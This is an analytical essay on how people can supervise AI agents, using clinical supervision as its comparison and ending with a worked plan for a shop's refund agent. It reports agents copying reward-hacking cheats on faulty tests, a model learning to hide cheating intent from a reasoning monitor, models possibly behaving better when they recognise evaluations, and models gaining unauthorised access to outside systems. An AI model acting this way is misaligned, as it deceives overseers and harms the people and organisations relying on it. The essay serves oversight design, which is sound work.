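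Still, a second model is less of a safeguard if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that society can be worse off when all decision-makers adopt the same scoring rule than when they rely on noisier, independent judgements, even if the rule looks best to each of them. A company can measure the overlap for its own task by planting errors and counting how many both models miss.

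### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. For example, if a test wrongly expected 2 + 3 to equal 6, an agent might write a program that returns 6 for that sum but adds correctly otherwise.

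When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and marked it as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents whose file showed only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated, apparently because they had been told in their instructions that code passing the tests would be accepted.

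A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

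Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the file, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. A physician who rejects an NP's bad prescription doesn't normally leave it where other NPs might copy it. Deleting rejected work might help, but Vaid did not test that. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When the cheat was unlabelled, 20% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 82% when the file marked the same cheat as accepted.

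Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating reached 30% after a few rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

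The experiments were artificial. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every problem had a test that no honest agent could pass, which may be rare in ordinary work. But many companies let agents build on one another's accepted work, so a careless approval there can affect agents that the approver doesn't supervise.

### A new version under the same name

Updates are a serious problem for independence thresholds, because a developer can replace an agent's model and leave its name unchanged.

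Even a better model can fail at things its predecessor did well. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of six families of models on judging whether a text is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3.1 was still the better model, because Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of the judgements that Llama 3.1 got right. So for every 1,000 judgements Llama 3 got right, Llama 3.1 got 67 of them wrong but corrected about 260 of Llama 3's mistakes. With a second set of instructions, nearly all the families lost more correct judgements between versions. Both Llama models are from 2024, so newer ones may differ.

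An update can also change an agent without changing its model. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) tested medical agents built on three models before and after revising their "skills", the reusable instructions they work from. Of 261 results, 117 went from wrong to right and only five from right to wrong. Four of those five came from one model, which gained 35 tasks overall but lost two on screening clinical evidence. A hospital that used it only to screen evidence would have been worse off after the update.

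Supervisors can't easily tell which cases a model will start getting wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs across six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, but other signals did better for harder maths and code. A supervisor who checks only the new version's low-confidence answers could therefore miss many of its new mistakes.

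An update can reduce an agent's total errors while increasing the number that reach customers. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and makes 200 errors, all in complicated cases that staff still check, and the staff catch every one. A new version makes only 100 errors, but 40 of them are in routine cases that staff no longer check, so the number that reach customers rises from zero to 40. Staff would catch these errors if the new version returned to full review, but an agent updated every month or two might never leave full review.

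### Uneven skill

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks its researchers gave them in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the weaker area core software engineering. An employer would expect an engineer who was reliable at the first kind of task to be at least passable at the second.

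This weakens any rule that lets experience with one kind of work count towards another, as an hours threshold does. It also makes an agent's average success rate a poor guide. If four-fifths of an agent's tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, it succeeds 68% of the time. If its users then switch to an equal split, its success rate falls to 52%, although the agent hasn't changed.

A rising success rate can mislead in the opposite direction. The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of the successful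 four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention from a person, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Such results are weak evidence of how the agent would do alone, like the record of an NP who phoned a physician about her hardest cases.

### Conduct under test

Chart review and proctoring show how a delegate works when someone may be looking. If an AI model can tell a test from ordinary work, it may behave better in the test, and a threshold based on test results could then release it from supervision too early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

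According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or happened because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in a recognisable test, so more tests of that kind won't settle the question.

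Training can also change what a reviewer sees. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained heavily, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

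An agent can also mistake real work for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic blamed the error and not the models' goals in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. A doctor who wrongly believed that her patient was an actor might take chances too, but with the patient in front of her, she could correct her mistake.

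An outside review of Anthropic's risk report shows that good behaviour by AI models proves little. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as models become more capable.

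The review was limited because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the company redacted nothing.

### A delegate who knows more and has no licence

Like a surgeon who defers to a nurse anesthetist, the supervisor of an AI agent may know much less than the agent about the task. This makes chart review less effective, because she can read every line and still not recognise a mistake. When the agent escalates a problem, she may also have to rely on the agent to explain it.

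Even specialists can struggle to keep up. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. The release also included formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check line by line. A supervisor who has a formal version doesn't need to follow the argument, but she does need to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Most work has no such check, though sometimes the result is easier to judge than the method. For example, someone who can't write a payment system can still see whether the supplier was paid.

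Agents may also produce more work than their supervisors can read. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher every day. A researcher who spent eight hours only reading their logs would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

A clinician who harms a patient can lose her licence, and losing privileges at one hospital affects her at the next. An agent has no licence to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change how the agent works. Restrictions on an agent also don't carry over between companies, so one company may stop an agent from making payments while another gives that job to an identical copy. The closest thing to disciplining an agent is retraining it, but in Baker's experiment retraining taught the model to hide what it was doing.

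### Clinicians have some of the same faults

One objection is that this comparison flatters clinicians. Physicians who learned from the same textbook share its mistakes, and a bad guideline can mislead a whole profession. Hospital staff may wash their hands more often while an auditor is on the ward. A surgeon who is good at thyroid operations may be a poor choice for hernia repair. People also copy rule-breaking, and Vaid cites experiments in which they broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had.

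This reply is mostly right about uneven skill. Hospitals already grant privileges one procedure at a time, and the same approach suits agents. The remaining difference is that supervisors can often guess where a new colleague will struggle, because they have a lifetime's experience of what people find hard, but they have to measure where an agent will struggle.

The reply is also partly right about behaviour under observation. A clinician can take more care when watched, but she can't suddenly acquire a skill, and an unannounced check of old charts limits how much she can adjust her work for the reviewer. Similar checks on an agent's ordinary work should be harder for it to recognise than a purpose-built test.

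Clinicians can share errors, but copies of an AI agent share them to a much greater degree. Clinicians with the same training have still seen different patients, and some will doubt a bad guideline. Such a guideline may also take years to reach every clinic, while a bad update can reach every copy of an agent in a day.

Updates to AI agents have no good parallel in medicine. A developer can replace the model behind an agent and keep the same name, without telling the people who oversee it. A clinician can also change, after an illness or a training course, but her employer knows who she is and roughly what happened to her.

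### What is easier with software

Software can record every command an agent runs and every file it opens, which is far more than a patient's chart shows of a clinician's work. After finding the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 370 working years. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

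Complete logs help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it excluded a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found that set in August while gathering material for METR. Logs are also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it, since, as Vaid notes, a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

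An automated reviewer may miss errors that it would make itself, but Vaid's results are encouraging. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats was gpt-5.6-luna, the same model that cheated so readily. Recognising a cheat in someone else's code was evidently easier for the model than avoiding one in its own. This may not be true of honest mistakes, where the reviewer has no explicit rule to check the work against.

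A supervisor can also give an agent the same case twice, which a clinician's supervisor can't do with a patient. Before a new version pays anyone, a company can run it on the last 2,000 invoices, for which it already knows the right answers, and check every one that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. This could replace much of the full review that an update would otherwise require. However, the stored invoices won't include suppliers that first appear next month, and a model that recognises it is being tested may be more careful than usual.

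Experiments on supervision are much easier to run with AI agents than with clinicians, because identical copies of an agent can work on the same problem under different conditions. In most of Vaid's experiments, 84 agents worked under each condition, usually six copies on each of 14 problems, and the conditions could differ by a single line of text. Telling agents in one such line that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent responsible cut copying from 96% to 68%.

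Finally, a developer can withdraw an agent everywhere at once, while a hospital that revokes a surgeon's privileges protects only its own patients. Help Net Security reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that some of the work later resumed under tighter restrictions. But a company that stops every copy of an agent may have no substitute, whereas a hospital that suspends one surgeon can ask another to operate.

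## Setting levels of autonomy for AI agents

Since 2025, several groups have published schemes that sort AI agents into levels of autonomy. The levels are fairly similar across schemes. The schemes differ more in what evidence an agent needs for promotion, who approves the promotion, and what causes a demotion.

### What moves an agent up or down

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work; a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice; and an approver, who deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. At the highest, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but can't otherwise intervene. Designers choose the level, so they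 can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone if its only tool is a calculator.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may work. Testers would first run the agent alone, then give it more and more human help until it reached a set success rate. This test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not how much harm it does when it fails. With a pass mark of 90%, an agent that handled 95% of refunds correctly and sent the other 5% to the wrong people would qualify for the top level.

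The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its levels of autonomy after job titles. An "Intern" may only read and report. A "Junior" recommends actions that a person must approve, a "Senior" acts and then notifies someone, and a "Principal" works alone within its domain. Josh Woodruff, whose company sells help with the framework, agreed to hand stewardship of the framework to the Alliance, an industry body for computer security, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026).

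*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets the level of autonomy separately for each skill, as hospitals do with privileges. The agent first observes, then drafts in isolation, then drafts for approval, and finally acts alone. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels for medical systems: raising alerts, making recommendations that clinicians review, and taking a limited direct part in the work.

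| Scheme | Evidence for promotion | Who authorises it | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The developer's case and the certifier's own tests | An outside certifier | A change to the model, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Two, four, then eight weeks at a level; accuracy above 95% for Senior and 99% for Principal; no critical incidents; security tests; business value | Technical and business owners, plus the security team from Senior and a risk committee for Principal | Any significant incident at Principal level |
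| Weber and Taneja | A correction rate that has fallen and is below a ceiling | A person, whose approval the system records | Too many corrections, or too much uncertainty about unfamiliar cases |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | "Accumulated evidence", with no number attached to the levels | Nobody named with the levels | None given with the levels |

The Alliance's article doesn't specify rules for demotion below the top level. According to a summary by the compliance company RuleMesh, *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), a critical incident at any level returns the agent to Intern, three minor incidents lower it by one level, and switching to a new model restarts the evaluation.

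A Junior's accuracy is the share of its recommendations that people accept, so it has the same weaknesses as any concordance rate. If reviewers approved as readily as Claude Code's users do, an agent would pass the 95% mark regardless of its quality. The article also sets a minimum number of weeks but no minimum number of cases. An agent that made 20 recommendations in four weeks, all accepted, could still be wrong 14% of the time.

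Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend "periodic seeded checks". Their formula also requires fewer corrections in the latest batch of work than three batches earlier, so an agent that needed no corrections in either batch can't be promoted. Dropping that condition and keeping the ceiling would fix this problem.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. An agent moves up a level of autonomy only if its score stays above a threshold for the whole window, but a safety failure moves it down immediately. Even after 50 correct actions, the upper bound on the error rate is 6%, which is a weak basis for moving an agent to the top level, where people check its work only afterwards.

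Most of these schemes make promotion slow and demotion fast. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval. *Soei* (2026), which covers coding agents, demotes an agent automatically if, for example, a model upgrade makes a tracked error measure worse. This approach makes sense when a wrong promotion is worse than a wrong demotion, but there is little evidence that any of these schemes reduces harm. The Alliance offers one anecdote about a hospital IT team. Weber and Taneja's pilot used an AI model to grade answers to 40–60 prompts per condition and didn't test the promotion rule.

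### Full autonomy and constant approval

Some researchers think agents with the highest level of autonomy shouldn't be built. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users cede control. An early mistake can lead to others, an outsider can hijack the agent, and people may trust it too much. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

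How much this rules out depends on which of the paper's two definitions of a fully autonomous agent is used. The first is an agent that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but the paper's table of levels includes any agent that creates and runs new code, which would include Claude Code. An agent that can only choose among three payment functions falls outside both definitions, even if nobody approves its payments. The paper bases its argument on a review of products and earlier research, and does not compare how much harm agents do at each level.

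Feng and colleagues partly agree, since they think the risks of their top level of autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible exceptions for closed environments where the agent can't affect the outside world, and for material so complex that a person's intervention would introduce errors.

At the other extreme, a company could require a person to approve every action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a reason for supervising agents while they work: nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand, and reviewing only the final output misses errors. But this supervision doesn't have to include approving every action. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's view that requiring such approval "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would rather ask whether people can monitor the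 agent and step in.

Anthropic, which sells agents and so benefits if people accept this view, has published some evidence for it. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which the automated classifier checked each action. Anthropic had a model grade the sessions. It also didn't assign users to either mode, so the people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

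*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of another agent, Devin. The reviewers' comments suggest that they were checking the code less carefully, though improvements in the agents might also have contributed to the rise.

Better prompts may help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests once they could see the agent's relevant past actions. A summary of the likely consequence seemed to help further, though the size of that gain was very uncertain. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more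 accurate.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, because a person can keep control without approving each step. For example, a person can set a daily spending limit that the agent can't change, and nobody has to approve anything until the agent reaches it. Deciding which actions still need a person's approval beforehand is harder, and depends on the task.

### A refund agent with three tasks

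Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and wants 20 copies of one agent to handle them. The Cloud Security Alliance lists refunds within limits as a suitable task for a Senior agent, but refunds differ in how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person's approval doesn't make an action reversible.

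The shop therefore splits the work into three tasks. About 800 requests a day are for store credit of up to $50, which the shop can cancel until the customer spends it. Another 180 are for refunds of up to $500 to the card the customer paid with, and these are hard to recover. The last 20 are for refunds to a different bank account. A thief would make the same request, and the shop would probably never get the money back.

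All the figures here are assumptions that a real shop would replace with its own. A reviewer costs $30 an hour and notices half of the errors in time, so d is 0.5. Review then pays for itself when the agent's error rate is above

c / (d × L)

The acceptable error rate comes to 5% for store credit, 2% for card refunds and 0.5% for transfers to a new account. The Alliance's 95% mark would suit store credit, but it would allow ten times the acceptable error rate for transfers.

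By the 3/n rule, the shop needs 3 / (d × limit) reviewed cases with no error found to show that the error rate is below this limit. This simplifies to 3L/c, which gives 120 cases for store credit, 300 for card refunds and 1,200 for transfers. The d cancels out only because a worse reviewer also raises the error rate at which review stops being worthwhile. If the shop's reviewers noticed 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, 300 card refunds with no error found would show only that the error rate was below about 7%. To keep the limit at 2%, the shop would need about 1,100.

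| | Store credit | Card refund | Transfer to a new account | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error (L) | $20 | $150 | $2,000 | Judgement |
| Time and cost of a review (c) | 1 minute, $0.50 | 3 minutes, $1.50 | 10 minutes, $5 | Judgement |
| Starting review | All, on the day of issue | All, before payment | All, before payment | Clinical evidence, indirectly |
| Clean cases needed | 120 | 300 | No number is enough | Arithmetic; judgement for transfers |
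| Later review | Random 5%, or 40 a day | Random 20%, or 36 a day | All 20 a day | Judgement, after calculating the delays |
| Cases per reviewer per day | 20 | 18 | 10 | Judgement |
| Alarm | Three errors noticed in about 60 checks | Three errors noticed in about 150 checks | Any error | Arithmetic; judgement for transfers |
| After a model update | 120 new clean cases | 300 new clean cases | Full review continues | Arithmetic for the counts, judgement for the restart |

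Evidence for direct supervision of invasive procedures indirectly supports the starting review. A wrong transfer, like a badly placed needle, does immediate damage, but no clinical study shows that this evidence applies to payments.

For transfers, collecting 1,200 clean cases would take 60 working days, and by the arithmetic the shop would then no longer need to review every transfer. The shop still reviews them all, because a thief who finds a trick that works will use it again, and past customers' honest requests provide little evidence about that risk.

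### The first ten days

For the first ten working days, the agent receives 12 requests for store credit and 30 for card refunds a day, chosen at random, plus all 20 transfers. Staff handle the rest as before. This produces 120 store credit cases and 300 card refund cases, and spreading them over two weeks exposes the agent to more kinds of request than one busy morning would. Including the planted errors described below, the reviews take about 55 hours and cost $1,640.

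The shop must first write down what counts as a wrong refund. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the shop's reviewers disagreed that much, the agent's record would depend on who checked its refunds.

A good agent can fail this trial. One that gets 0.5% of card refunds wrong, a quarter of the limit, has a 47% chance of completing 300 cases without anyone noticing an error. Allowing one restart after the shop has fixed the cause raises its chance of passing to 72%. A restart also raises the chance of passing for an agent at the 2% limit, from 5% to about 10%, so the shop allows only one. If the agent passes, the manager responsible for refunds decides whether to promote it and records the decision.

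### Ordinary running costs

After the agent's promotion, two reviewers together check 96 real cases and four planted errors a day. This takes 6.2 hours and costs $187, whereas checking every case would take 25.7 hours and cost $770. If the agent's error rates are a quarter of the limits, the extra reviews would cost $596 a day and prevent about $149 worth of errors.

Each reviewer sees at most 50 cases a day, because people in Anthropic's test caught very little after 50 prompts. This cap is a judgement, since that test was about coding, and the anesthesia study supports limiting a supervisor's workload but doesn't give a number for refunds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a company pause low-priority agents, slow the work or add reviewers when the load exceeds such a limit.

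The alarm is a CUSUM chart with the level set at 3 and an acceptable error rate of a quarter of the limit. If the error rate for card refunds rose to 2%, the alarm would go off after roughly 410 checks, or 11 days. False alarms would come about once every 7,100 checks, or 200 days. For store credit, the alarm would detect a rise to 5% in about four days and give a false alarm about every 70 days. The checked cases have to be chosen at random, because a sample of suspicious refunds would set off the alarm too often.

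When an alarm sounds, every copy of the agent goes back to asking for approval on that task, and the manager must start an investigation the same day. The clinical evidence for giving the manager this duty is indirect: it comes from the French surgical departments that benefited from control charts. Checking every card refund would need three more reviewers under the cap. The shop therefore has a few staff handle some refunds themselves, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests, so that they stay in practice and can step in.

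### A new model version

Before an update goes live, the shop runs the new version on old requests with known answers. AWS describes a similar check for changes to an agent's instructions or tools, in which a single unauthorised action in an adversarial test blocks the release. But *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that evidence from a test environment may not carry over to live work, so the new version must also repeat the ten-day trial.

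During the trial, the old version handles the other store credits and card refunds. Each update therefore adds 17 hours of review, or $510, which the shop can afford every month or two. This works only if the supplier keeps both versions running for two weeks, so the shop should get that in the contract. If the supplier withdraws the old version immediately, the shop has to check everything at $770 a day or go back to handling refunds by hand.

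### A reviewer who approves everything

Suppose both reviewers approve every refund unread during the first trial, and the agent gets 10% of card refunds wrong. The record looks perfect, so the shop promotes the agent to handle 180 card refunds a day. It then pays 18 wrong refunds a day, which costs the shop $2,700 a day. The alarm does not go off because it counts only errors that someone notices. If an audit finds the problem after 60 working days, the shop will have lost $162,000.

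Planted errors would reveal this far sooner. Each day, every reviewer receives one faulty card refund and one faulty transfer among the real ones. If the reviewer approves a planted error, the software cancels it, so no money leaves the shop. Reviewers know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. Eight misses in a row trigger a check on the reviewer, so a reviewer who approves everything is checked after four days. By then the agent on trial has made 12 wrong card refunds, which cost $1,800. A reviewer who notices half of the planted errors would trigger the check by bad luck about once in 255 working days.

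If only one reviewer stopped reading, the other would almost certainly stop the agent. She would check 150 of the card refunds and notice an error in about 5% of them, so her chance of finding no errors is about one in 2,000.

A careless reviewer is harder to spot from the losses when the agent is good. If the agent's error rates are a quarter of the limits, he lets through only about $22 of extra errors a day. His inattention harms the shop later, when the agent gets worse and nobody notices.

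Planted errors also let the shop check its assumption about d. After the ten-day trial, it has results for 40 of them. If the reviewers caught 20, the true catch rate is probably between a third and two-thirds, so the shop should collect more results before relying on the estimate. Reusing the agent's real mistakes, with new names and amounts, would keep the planted errors from being too easy to spot. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, so the catch rate could drop if the planting stopped.

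AWS also tests its agents on invented cases with known answers, but these tests can't show whether the people who review the agents are paying attention.

### A flaw in every copy

In *Preventing agentic AI drift*, Amla (2026) gives the illustration of a customer service agent that let a customer talk it into a refund against company policy. The customer left a glowing review, and the agent began granting refunds more freely. Amla works for Kyndryl, which sells controls for such problems. If the shop's 20 copies of the agent share what they learn, all of them could start granting refunds more freely on the same day.

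The cost depends on how common the wrong refunds are and whether reviewers recognise them:

| Share of card refunds that are wrong | What reveals the flaw | Delay | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, and reviewers notice half | The alarm, after about 30 checks | Less than a day | 27 ($4,050) |
| 2%, and reviewers notice half | The alarm, after about 410 checks | 11 days | 37 ($5,550) |
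| 20%, and reviewers notice none | A weekly count of returned goods | 5 working days | 180 ($27,000) |
| 20%, and reviewers notice none | A quarterly audit | 60 working days | 2,160 ($324,000) |

When reviewers notice half the errors, the smaller flaw costs slightly more than the large one because it takes much longer to detect. The worst case is a flaw that reviewers can't see. For example, a customer may claim to have posted back a pair of shoes and attach a forged receipt that fools both the agent and the reviewer. Neither more review nor planted errors of other kinds would help. The shop can find this kind of flaw by comparing refunds with the goods that reach its warehouse, because that check doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the request.

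A weekly count is still too slow if the trick spreads online. If 2,000 people used it overnight, when nobody is reviewing, the agent would pay out $300,000 at $150 each. The shop therefore limits card refunds to 270 a day, one and a half times the usual number, and the software holds any further refunds for a person. The shop can then lose at most $40,500 overnight. The limit has to cover all 20 copies of the agent together, because a limit of 270 per copy would allow all 2,000 payments.
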